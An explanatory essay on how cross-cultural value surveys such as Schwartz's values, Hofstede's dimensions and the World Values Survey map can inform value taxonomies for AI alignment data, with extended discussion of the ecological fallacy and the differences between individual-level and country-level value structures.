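# Cross-cultural value surveys and the design of value taxonomies for alignment data

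## What a value taxonomy is and where the common lists come from

A value taxonomy is a defined list of values, often arranged in a hierarchy, that researchers use to label or sample data. A value is a broad goal or standard, such as security or independence, that a person or a society treats as important when making choices. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have drawn up lists of values for decades, mostly to compare people or countries by questionnaire. More recently, developers of large language models have borrowed these lists to describe alignment data, the examples that shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text.

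### Instruction data and preference data

Instruction data consists of requests, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Suppose a user's father wants them to take over the family bakery, but a design firm in another city has offered them a job, and they ask what to do. A paid writer writes a good reply, perhaps one that helps the user work out what they want from the next ten years.

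Preference data records a choice between answers. For example, the bakery request might have two replies, one urging the user to accept the design job because it is their life, and the other suggesting they talk to the father first and look for an arrangement that keeps the bakery in the family. If an annotator, a person hired to judge answers, picks the second, the dataset stores it as "chosen" and the first as "rejected", and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe this as the typical set-up in alignment research, in which a model generates two responses and human raters, other models or a mix of both decide which is better.

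Neither record mentions a value, so someone has to add labels, which can go in several places, such as on the request or on the replies. A label on the request might read "independence against family duty". Labels on the two replies would mark one as expressing independence and the other as expressing family duty. Together with the annotator's choice, the reply labels make the bakery example a small piece of evidence that the dataset rewards family duty over independence. A hundred thousand such comparisons would give a profile of the dataset. Instruction data has no rejected answers, so it can show which values the model answers express, but not which values they were preferred over.

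Even the fuller record doesn't show why the annotator picked the second reply. The label describes what that reply expresses, but the annotator may have picked it because it was clearer or longer, or because it offered a concrete next step.

### Values, attitudes, norms and preferences

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed the features of values on which most researchers agree. He described a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving. It applies across situations, guides how people choose and judge, and has a rank among their other values. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

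An attitude is a judgement of a particular thing, such as abortion, immigration or people who move away for work. A norm is a rule about what people ought to do in a given setting, for example that the eldest child takes over the shop. Respect for parents could be the value behind both that norm and an attitude towards people who move away. The same value can also support different norms. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, points out that two societies can both value achievement and still differ enormously about what to achieve, how to achieve it and when striving is appropriate.

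The distinction between values and attitudes is less clear in practice. According to the European Social Survey (2023), survey researchers think of values as deep, abstract motivations but usually measure them with sets of attitude questions about specific areas of life.

A preference is the simplest of these notions, since it only means that someone favours one option over another. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to assume that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. A literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), puts the relation the other way round and defines moral and social values partly as factors that lead to preferences. That definition seems better. If values produce preferences along with taste, haste and the wording of the options, then inferring a value from a preference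 takes an argument, and often more data. Some preference data is plainly about taste or style. For example, Zhong and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, listed conciseness, humour and formality among the preferences to optimise for.

### Four borrowed lists

Four older frameworks recur in alignment research. They differ in who answered the questions, what the questions were about, and whether the resulting list describes individuals or societies.

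**Schwartz's basic values.** Schwartz started from the theory that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups going, and that they express these requirements as goals they can talk about. He derived ten kinds of value from this theory and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone pursuing personal success (achievement) will often neglect people who need help (benevolence). The table follows the order of the circle, so universalism in the last row neighbours self-direction in the first.

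| Value | Goal | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by socially recognised standards | Ambitious, capable |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
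| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | National security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Obedient, honouring parents and elders |
| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | Devout, humble |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Helpful, honest |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, protecting the environment |

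Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and local collaborators tested the theory on 25,863 people in 44 countries. Of the 97 samples, 83 consisted of schoolteachers or university students. Respondents rated 56 items as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). The scale includes a negative point because one culture may reject a value that another admires. Collaborators could also add local values they thought were missing, and they did so in 19 samples.

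Schwartz analysed each sample separately to see which items the same people rated similarly, so the ten values describe how individuals organise their priorities. He drew up a different list for whole countries.

The borders between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz regarded the circle as a continuum and called its divisions "conceptually convenient decisions about where one fuzzy set ends and another begins". Annotators using the list soon meet borderline cases. The reply about talking to the father could count as conformity, which includes honouring parents, or as tradition, and two careful annotators might disagree without either being wrong. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, for instance by splitting self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action. This made each label more exact but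 added more borders between labels.

The 56-item survey is one of several questionnaires in use. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, Schwartz presents four, including a 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses as its Human Values Scale. Respondents to this version read short portraits of people and say how similar each person is to them.

**Hofstede's national dimensions.** Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked from more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries had filled in. Using a single employer let him compare otherwise similar people across countries, though IBM staff around 1970 were not representative of any country's population. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to analyse the answers person by person and found, after "a long struggle", that they made much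 more sense as country averages.

The current model has six dimensions:

- power distance, which concerns how a society handles inequality
- uncertainty avoidance, its level of stress about an unknown future
- individualism versus collectivism, how closely people belong to primary groups
- masculinity versus femininity, how it divides emotional roles between women and men
- long-term versus short-term orientation, whether effort goes towards the future or towards the present and past
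- indulgence versus restraint, how freely people may gratify their desires

Many of the questions are about work. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and rate how important its features would be. The opening items, which also appear in a Czech edition of the *Values Survey Module 2013*, include time for private life, a boss one can respect, recognition for good work and job security.

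Hofstede found only four of the six dimensions in the IBM data. Long-term orientation came from a survey of students in 23 countries, in which Michael Harris Bond and colleagues used questions developed with Chinese employees and managers. Indulgence came from Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey. The list grew when researchers asked different questions, because no statistical method can recover a value that the questionnaire left out.

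Hofstede's dimensions describe societies. Geert Hofstede BV, the copyright holder, allows free academic use of its *Values Survey Module* with matched samples from two or more societies, but not for comparing individuals. People who calculate their own scores learn mainly about themselves, and cannot tell how much of the result reflects the society that raised them.

**The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.** The World Values Survey interviews samples meant to represent whole national populations. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has reached more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to map countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays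 in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin.

The map is based on ten variables, several of which are very specific attitudes. In the wording given in International Futures' *World Value Survey Data*, respondents rate from 1 to 10 whether homosexuality and abortion can ever be justified, and say how proud they are of their nationality. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, then gives each country a score on the two axes. So this framework, too, describes societies. Turning it into labels for single answers takes some care, because a model's reply about abortion relates to one of the ten variables and provides little information about the other nine.

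World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also treats countries' movement along these axes, towards secular and self-expression values, as an "emancipatory moral progression". Dataset builders can use the axes without accepting that judgment, but they should know about it.

**Moral Foundations Theory.** Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out to explain moral judgement, drawing on anthropology, evolutionary theory and psychology. The theory usually lists five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision of its questionnaire split fairness into equality and proportionality. In the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to their judgements of right and wrong. They then rate their agreement with a series of moral statements, and the resulting scores describe the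 person answering. Much of the early data came from volunteers, many of them American, who visited the research website YourMorals.org. Haidt and colleagues used the data largely to compare liberals with conservatives. The list is narrower than Schwartz's, since it omits ambition, pleasure and novelty, and it would leave much of the bakery dilemma unlabelled.

### What alignment papers do instead

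Most alignment research has not used these lists or any other. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers on alignment, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Two co-authors read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. In 91%, there was no statement of whose values the model should follow. A rare exception was OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

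These percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues report about 85% overall agreement between annotators, but the figures for individual questions in the same paper average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, annotators agreed 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.22 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Three of the four starting papers also have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so a high share of preference-based work is to be expected among the papers that cite them. Despite both problems, most of these papers probably did leave values undefined, but the exact figure of 79% may be inaccurate.

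Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic", because people settle conflicts between values by ranking them. They prefer anthropological accounts in which a value gets its meaning from the situation, so they don't recommend that the field simply adopt Schwartz. The charge of monism is hard to square with his method, since he had people rate values instead of ranking them, partly because they may find some values impossible to compare. The point about situations is stronger. If achievement means passing an exam for one's family in one place and outdoing one's colleagues in another, a single label will hide the difference. The only way to address this in a taxonomy is with definitions and examples that annotators from several cultures have tested.

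Anyone who builds or inspects alignment data therefore has to work out how to define and sample value dimensions so that a list made in one place, or made to describe countries, still works for the people whose choices make up the dataset. They also need a way to tell which values a dataset already contains and which of them it rewards.

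## Why patterns among countries do not describe persons

Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel axes describe countries, whereas alignment data records the choices of individual people. Applying country-level patterns to individuals can lead to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring a relation among persons from a relation among group averages. Suppose that in countries where people rate family duty highly, they tend to rate personal ambition low. Within every one of those countries, the more dutiful people could still be the more ambitious ones, so the pattern among countries does not show that dutiful people are unambitious.

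### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth among 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson calculated each correlation for persons, then for the percentages in the 48 states, and then for the percentages in the Census Bureau's nine groups of states. A correlation ranges from −1, where one thing falls as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together.

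| Illiteracy correlated with | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | +0.20 | +0.77 | +0.95 |
| Being born abroad | +0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |

About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. A later check found errors in the state data, and correcting them changed the state-level correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy from −0.53 to −0.46.

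For race the sign stays the same. Of the Black Americans in Robinson's table, 84% were literate, but someone who had only the division figures would think that race almost entirely determined who could read.

Group percentages don't show how many people have both traits, which is the information that would prevent these mistakes. In New England, 76,000 residents were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The census counted 4,000 who were both, but the totals alone would allow any number from zero to 76,000.

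The size of the areas also affects the correlations. Both grew stronger when Robinson merged states into divisions, and he argued mathematically that merging areas generally has this effect. Value researchers who merge countries into a few cultural zones should therefore expect stronger correlations too.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

Robinson also gave an equation that links the two levels. Spieß (2009), in *Performing within and between analysis (WABA) in Stata*, arranges it as a sum of two parts, which comes to this:

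r = η_x η_y r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) r_within

For two values, x and y, measured on people in many countries, the terms are:

- r, the correlation between x and y over all persons, ignoring country
- η_x and η_y (eta), the square roots of the shares of variance in x and in y that lie between countries, where variance is the usual measure of how widely scores spread
- r_between, the correlation between the country averages of x and y, with each country weighted by its number of respondents
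- r_within, the correlation between x and y after subtracting from each person's scores the averages for their country

The equation holds because every score is a country average plus the person's difference from it. Those differences sum to zero within each country, so the averages and the differences contribute separately to the total. The terms in front of the two correlations measure how much of the spread comes from each part.

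Take two values with 12% of their variance between countries. Both etas are then √0.12, or about 0.35, and their product is 0.12. Let the country averages correlate at −0.8, and persons within countries at +0.3:

r = 0.12 × (−0.8) + 0.88 × 0.3 = −0.096 + 0.264 ≈ +0.17

A researcher with only the country averages would report that the two values are strongly opposed, although they are weakly positively correlated across all persons. Even a correlation of −1 among countries would lower the overall correlation only to +0.14. The correlations of −0.8 among countries and +0.3 within them would cancel out only if about 27% of the variance lay between countries.

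Spieß illustrates both extremes with a teaching dataset of 40 people in 20 pairs. Negotiation and satisfaction scores correlate at +0.76 overall but at −0.20 when averaged by pair, because more than 90% of the variance lies within pairs. Performance and task clarity correlate at −0.96 overall, and nearly all of that correlation comes from differences between pairs.

Eta is easy to overestimate in small groups. With only a few people per country, chance alone makes the country averages differ. If a dataset had five annotators from each of 40 countries, and the countries did not truly differ, about 20% of the variance would still appear to lie between them. *Covariance Theoreom Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*, Bliese's manual page for a program that performs this split, omits some popular rules for interpreting eta because they depend so heavily on group size.

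### The reverse error

It is just as wrong to assume that a pattern among persons holds among groups. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a methods guide, calls this the atomistic fallacy.

In value research, this error usually occurs when a researcher builds a country index. The researcher notices that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with another, adds the two answers together and averages the sums by country. But the statements may not go together among countries. In the figures above, countries high on x are low on y, so the two mostly cancel when added. Assuming both averages vary equally across countries, the index would have a fifth of the variance it would have if they were unrelated. The ranking of countries would depend on the differences that remained.

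A correlation among countries can have the opposite sign among individuals, and real cases are not hard to find. *Mind the level*, a critique of two studies that drew conclusions about individuals from national data, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations. But reviews of research on individuals find that religious people are more satisfied. An index that combined religiosity and life satisfaction because they correlate positively among individuals would make little sense as a ranking of countries.

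Studying only individuals can also hide causes that act on a whole society. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reexamined the 1930 census and found that differences in racial and immigrant make-up could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. State laws that segregated schools had strong effects on illiteracy, most of all among Black residents. Something similar could happen with values. In a country without public pensions, for example, most people might rate family duty highly whatever their temperament, and a study of that country alone would not reveal why.

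### Hofstede's country averages

After his person-by-person analysis failed, Hofstede averaged the answers to each question within each country and ran a factor analysis on the averages. He then wrote formulas to turn the averages into country scores, most of which fall between 0 and 100. In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, Brewer and Venaik (2014) reprint his correlations at the individual and country levels for the questions used for two of the dimensions.

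| Dimension | Pair of questions | Persons | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Employees not afraid to disagree; own manager seen as autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Power distance | Employees not afraid to disagree; preference for a consultative manager | +0.03 | +0.53 |
| Power distance | Own manager seen as autocratic or persuasive; preference for a consultative manager | +0.07 | −0.53 |
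| Uncertainty avoidance | Belief in following rules; intention to stay in the job | +0.14 | +0.58 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Belief in following rules; stress at work | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Intention to stay in the job; stress at work | −0.11 | +0.44 |

The country figures cover 53 countries, and the figures for persons are medians over five occupational groups. Among countries, the questions correlate enough to be treated as one named dimension, but among persons they barely correlate. The correlation in the last row also changes sign. In countries where employees plan to stay longer, they also report more stress, but within an occupation, stressed employees are slightly less inclined to stay. Writing for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede suggests that such reversals occur because individuals in a society "often supplement each other".

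Geert Hofstede BV tells researchers not to use the *Values Survey Module* to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or to study one country without a matched sample from another, meaning a sample alike in everything but culture. A survey of nurses in Portugal alone could not show whether a high score came from Portuguese culture or from nursing. The company also asks commercial research projects to get its permission, for which it may charge, so an AI developer could not simply copy the questions into a product study.

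### Published misuse

Brewer and Venaik argue that a country's score does not describe its people even on average, so comparing large groups does not avoid the fallacy, as many researchers think it does. If fearlessness towards managers and a preference for consultative bosses are unrelated among persons, their combination is not a trait that anyone has more or less of, and so it has no average. *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* likewise concludes, for marketing, that the scores cannot characterise individuals or sub-groups within a country.

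This objection does not apply to single questions. If employees in one country say more often that they are afraid to disagree with their managers, that is true of those employees on average. The problem arises when someone combines a person's answers to all three questions and calls the result that person's power distance.

Brewer and Venaik wanted to show that the error reaches good journals, so they searched five, each from a different field, for the latest article that clearly committed it. Tosi and Greckhamer, in an article on chief executives' pay in 23 countries, reasoned that people in individualistic cultures emphasise their own needs over their group's. Steensma, Marino and Dickson, studying alliances between small firms, wrote that people from "feminine" countries tend to be less aggressive and more modest. In both articles, the supposed traits of individuals came from scores for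 countries.

An article on advertising by Deleersnyder and colleagues shows how hard such explanations are to refute. They predicted that advertising budgets would track the business cycle more closely in collectivist countries, because managers there would follow the herd. When the data showed no such relation, they suggested that pressure from managers' own groups might have counteracted the herding, so they used the managers' presumed collectivism both to justify the prediction and to explain its failure.

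Five articles picked for their clarity can't show how common the error is. Hofstede cites a 2006 review of 180 studies, 100 of which had applied his dimensions to individuals. But that count includes both studies that gave people their country's score and studies that used their own questions to measure individuals, which need not involve any fallacy.

Brewer and Venaik partly blame Hofstede for the confusion between countries and persons. He defined uncertainty avoidance by how far "the members of a culture feel threatened" by unknown situations, which describes persons, and readers understood it that way. Brewer and Venaik recommend labels that fit the level being described, whether country or person. A taxonomy for alignment data could follow this advice by keeping "individualism" for countries and calling the personal value something else, such as independence.

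Brewer and Venaik's case is weaker against GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a later project that surveyed middle managers to build its own country dimensions. They quote GLOBE researchers who described their uncertainty avoidance questions as extremely weakly related to one another within societies, but the figures are less extreme than that description suggests. Loadings, which measure how closely each question follows the underlying dimension, run from 0.37 to 0.58 within societies and from 0.70 to 0.93 between them. Many questionnaires for individuals have loadings similar to those within societies.

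McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), goes further than Brewer and Venaik. He argues that Hofstede, GLOBE and many of their followers treat national culture as the only cause of what people do, which he calls the ecological mono-deterministic fallacy. He points out that analysing questionnaires could never establish such a cause, because the data contain no observations of behaviour. Behaviour also varies enormously within countries, and Hofstede himself calculated that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in his data.

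McSweeney gives the example of a chairman of Daimler-Chrysler who decided against a Japanese manager for a plant in India, convinced that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together, although the plant's workers were mainly Muslims. McSweeney also cites Schwartz's example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group only because its members have made up their minds and disagree.

McSweeney is right that the surveys contain no evidence of causation. Countries may still influence the people in them, and he accepts that laws and institutions can make behaviour uniform. The segregation laws in the reanalysis of Robinson's data are an example. McSweeney objects to inferring a country's influence from a score for shared values.

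### Schwartz's defence of averaging

In 2014 Schwartz, who used separate lists for individuals and for countries, defended averaging people's answers by country even though nationality explains so little about persons. He described culture as a "latent, hypothetical construct" that researchers can only infer from its manifestations. On this view, culture is external to persons. People encounter it in schools, laws and everyday expectations, and it influences their values alongside temperament and experience. Wide disagreement within a country is therefore no objection to averaging, because each respondent is like one weak item in a long test, a poor measure alone but useful when averaged with many others.

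The argument has a standard formula. Let n be the number of respondents per country and ICC the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in a score that lies between countries. Then:

reliability = n(ICC) / (1 + (n − 1)ICC)

Reliability here means the share of the variance in country averages that reflects real differences between countries rather than chance in who took part. If the total variance is 1, real differences contribute ICC and chance contributes the remaining variance divided by n, or (1 − ICC)/n. Dividing the first contribution by the sum of both gives the formula. The table shows the reliability for ICCs of 0.10 and 0.04, the second of which is close to Hofstede's figure.

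| Respondents per country | Reliability at ICC = 0.10 | Reliability at ICC = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

So Schwartz's argument holds for country averages. With 150 respondents per country, the average is reliable even for a value on which people in the same country differ widely, but five annotators per country are far too few for that.

The formula rests on assumptions that value surveys rarely meet in full. The first is that respondents are independent random draws from their country. If they are all teachers, whatever teachers have in common won't average out, and a bigger sample will only measure teachers more precisely. The formula also assumes that respondents are equally informative, that the question means the same thing everywhere, and that people use the answer scale in the same way. If they don't, a national habit of agreeing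 with every statement would look like a real difference in values and raise the reliability. Finally, the formula assumes that each country has one culture to measure. If a country is divided between two communities with different values, its average can be very reliable without describing either community.

A country's average can be highly reliable and still predict individual scores poorly. At an ICC of 0.10, guessing each person's score from their country's exact average would reduce the typical error by only about 5% compared with guessing the worldwide average for everyone.

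### Counting people instead of averaging them

Witte and colleagues (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, think Schwartz's averages contradict his own theory of individuals. In his circle of ten values, people who put stimulation first should put tradition near the bottom, and vice versa. If half of a country's people were of each kind, its averages would put both values in the middle, just as they would if everyone were lukewarm about both. Witte and colleagues also object that test designers drop items that don't correlate with the rest, but survey researchers don't check whether the respondents in a country resemble one another before averaging them.

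Their alternative is to count how many people in a country have each kind of profile. They used two rounds of the European Social Survey, with 53,441 and 38,974 usable respondents from 30 countries in all, and proceeded as follows:

1. They derived ten ideal profiles from the circle. In the stimulation profile, stimulation comes first, its neighbours hedonism and self-direction share the next places, and tradition, conformity and security, on the far side, come last.
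2. They correlated each respondent's scores on the ten values with all ten ideal profiles.
3. They assigned the respondent to the best-fitting profile if that correlation reached 0.50, and otherwise counted the person as unclassified.
4. They calculated the percentage of people in each of the eleven classes for every country, and ranked the classes by size.
5. They compared the countries' rankings using principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis.

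Universalism was the best fit for 32.0% of people in Finland but 2.0% in Lithuania. About 30% of all respondents fitted none of the ten profiles, and the share ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel. Since 0.50 is a lenient threshold, the circle evidently describes the priorities of many Europeans poorly, which an average does not show.

The last two steps are less convincing. Witte and colleagues report two dimensions that together account for 95% of the variance. One is associated with universalism and self-direction and dominates in the Nordic countries, while the other is associated with conformity and tradition and is stronger in Eastern Europe. But countries' positions on the two correlate at −0.92, so the countries fall almost on a single line, and a statistical check of the number of dimensions slightly favoured a single dimension. The analysis also included two identical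 entries for each country that had taken part in only one round. The method starts from the whole distribution, but it assigns each person to a single class and then replaces each class's percentage with a rank. A class with 32% of the people and one with 20% are therefore only one rank apart if no other class falls between them.

Witte and colleagues acknowledge that their data are almost entirely European and that their method is more cumbersome than averaging. Their case for counts is stronger than their case for the two dimensions. Dataset builders can calculate both counts and averages if they keep every person's answers, which they can't recover from averages alone.

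### Country scores in personas and labels

A persona is a short description of someone whose answers a language model should imitate. Developers who want personas from many countries can't reliably fill in the values from published country scores, because a country's scores don't reveal a person's values. One person's scores also don't reveal their country's culture.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 personas for each of 40 countries and gives each one its country's averages on the two values from the worked example. All of the variance among these personas lies between countries, compared with 12% among real people. The correlation between the values is −0.8, compared with +0.17 among real people. A model trained on answers written for these personas would learn that people who prize one value reject the other. Adding random variation to each value separately would restore the spread, but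 the correlation would be −0.10, which still has the wrong sign. The developer could get both the spread and the correlation right by drawing each persona's complete set of answers from a real survey respondent.

Country scores also exaggerate how much any two people are likely to differ. Suppose a value has an ICC of 0.10 and its scores are normally distributed. A random person from a country at about the 84th percentile of countries will then outscore a random person from a country at the 16th about 68% of the time. Personas built on the country scores would get the order wrong in nearly a third of such pairs.

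Training labels can go wrong in the same way. In the bakery example, suppose an annotator from a country with a high collectivism score picks the reply that urges the user to take the design job. A label derived from the annotator's country would record a preference for family duty, the opposite of what the annotator chose. If an auditor later used these labels to compare annotators from different countries, the auditor would find only the differences that the country scores had introduced. It is safer to record the annotator's country in a separate field and label the replies by what they express. The country scores can still help a developer decide where to recruit annotators, since that is a choice between countries.

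## What cross-national surveys found about value structure and variation

Answers to Hofstede's questions formed clear dimensions across countries but almost none across individuals. His questionnaire may be a special case, since it dealt mostly with work and he derived its dimensions only from country averages. Schwartz's surveys allow a fairer test of isomorphism, the degree to which values have the same structure across individuals and across countries. They also show how much countries differ, which matters when recruiting annotators by nationality.

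### Schwartz's list for societies

Schwartz's second list describes what a society expects of its members. He derived it from three problems that every society has to cope with to survive, according to *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023).

| Problem | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far people are independent of their group | Autonomy: people develop their own ideas and pursue their own pleasures | Embeddedness: people find meaning in the group and keep up its order and traditions |
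| How to get people to work together | Egalitarianism: people cooperate voluntarily, as moral equals | Hierarchy: people accept ranked roles and the duties that come with them |
| How to use people and nature | Harmony: people fit into the world as it is | Mastery: people change the world through ambition and effort |

Autonomy has an intellectual form (ideas) and an affective one (pleasure and excitement), which makes seven orientations in all. Like the ten individual values, they form a circle.

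Researchers measure Schwartz's individual values and cultural orientations with the same questions, using each person's answers for the values and country averages for the orientations. Items that measure a single value can therefore belong to different orientations. The European Social Survey has three items for universalism, and Dülmer and colleagues assign each to a different orientation: equal treatment to egalitarianism, care for nature to harmony, and listening to people unlike oneself to intellectual autonomy. They seem to have had doubts about the last assignment, since their country scores count that item towards egalitarianism. Separate values can also combine into one orientation, as conformity, tradition and security do in embeddedness.

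Values may have to be grouped differently for individuals than for societies. Schwartz places humility under tradition, far from power, in his list for individuals, but under hierarchy, with authority and wealth, in his list for societies. Few people who crave authority also value humility, but a society with firm ranks needs some people to command and others to defer, so its average ratings of both can be high.

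In *Values*, a 2011 chapter, Schwartz asks whether individual values and cultural orientations need separate theories. He treats individual values as an aspect of personality, and cultural orientations as norms that underlie and justify a society's institutions. The two could have different structures, but this has to be tested with data.

### Comparing the two maps

In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) used multidimensional scaling to map the items in Schwartz's survey, once for individuals and once for countries. This method places items with similar patterns of answers close together on a plane. Two items are close on the individual map if the same people rate both highly, and close on the country map if the same countries do.

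Such maps have no natural orientation or scale, so two maps with the same structure can look different. Fischer and colleagues therefore used generalized Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, reflects and resizes the maps until matching items are as close together as possible. The remaining distances show how much the structures differ.

Fischer and colleagues compared the structure of values at the individual and country levels, using data from 53 and from 66 countries. The two structures were substantially similar, but the indices of agreement fell somewhat short of isomorphism. The researchers attributed part of this gap to the number of countries and part to specific items that changed position between levels.

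A correlation calculated from few cases is imprecise. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 with 53 countries, compared with 0.005 with 40,000 people. Chance alone would therefore move some items on the country map, even if the underlying structures were identical. This makes the shortfall weaker evidence for two separate theories.

Some shifts recurred across the European Social Survey rounds of 2002, 2004 and 2006. Items near the power and achievement side of the circle had more socially focused positions on the country map than on the map of individuals, and the shifts were small and nearly the same each time. But the three rounds are closer to one independent test than to three, because mostly the same countries took part in each and their averages change slowly.

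Dülmer and colleagues modelled both levels at once. They had 361,269 respondents from 39 countries or parts of countries, counting Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgium, German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, and the former East and West Germany separately. Each had six survey rounds, giving 234 units. They used multilevel confirmatory factor analysis, which splits each item's variance into a part within units and a part between them, then tests a proposed set of dimensions for each part.

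The 21 items could not distinguish all ten values among individuals or all seven orientations among countries. Among individuals, power merged with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. Among countries, hierarchy merged with mastery, and the two kinds of autonomy merged with each other, which left five orientations. These five still overlapped heavily. Embeddedness correlated at 0.91 with the combined hierarchy and mastery factor, and autonomy correlated at 0.85 with egalitarianism. If people in some countries tend to answer "like me" to every portrait, that would raise such correlations, and the formulas for the simple country averages do not correct for it.

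The country model also had to be adjusted to fit the data. One measure of misfit at the country level was 0.175, where the usual standard is 0.08 or less. It fell to 0.071 after Dülmer and colleagues let seven items count towards a second orientation. Theory allowed these additions, but the data had suggested them, so the better fit partly reflects tuning the model to the same data. They call the result "acceptable, albeit not optimal". They did not compare it with a model that used the same values at both levels, so the study shows that Schwartz's list for societies is workable in Europe, but not that his list for persons would do worse there.

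Some of the country scores correlate plausibly with other measures. Embeddedness correlated at 0.79 with perceived corruption and at −0.69 with human development. Autonomy should in theory rise with development, but the correlation was only 0.16. Four of the six autonomy items had intraclass correlations of 0.05 or less. The averages are precise because each unit had about 1,500 respondents, but when real differences between countries are this small, a slightly stronger word in one translation can change the ranking.

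Overall, the structures are similar enough that Hofstede's near-total mismatch looks exceptional. A single list of values used for both levels would be roughly right about most values and wrong about a few, including humility.

### How much countries differ

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much values vary between countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three datasets, each with a different way of measuring values.

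| Questionnaire | Sample | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative, European | 19 | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Fischer and Schwartz also tested and ruled out two other explanations for this result, response style and the reference-group effect. In the reference-group effect, people rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so a very dutiful person in a very dutiful country reports being average.

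Schwartz and Anat Bardi had earlier found much the same order of priorities in more than 56 countries. According to Hanel's (2018) summary in *The perception of family city and country values is often biased*, people rated benevolence highest, followed by self-direction and universalism, and rated stimulation, tradition and power lowest.

If a culture is a system of shared meanings, a value that measures it should be one that people within a country agree on and that differs between countries. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity was a good candidate.

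The intraclass correlation does not distinguish a value that is closer to common ground from one that is disputed everywhere. Suppose that on a six-point scale the ratings of one value have a variance of 0.05 between countries and 0.45 within them, while the ratings of another have variances of 0.20 and 1.80. Both values have an intraclass correlation of 0.10, but about two-thirds of a country's people are within 0.7 points of its average on the first and within 1.3 points on the second. A dataset builder who saw only the intraclass correlations would treat the two values alike, so looking at both variances is worthwhile.

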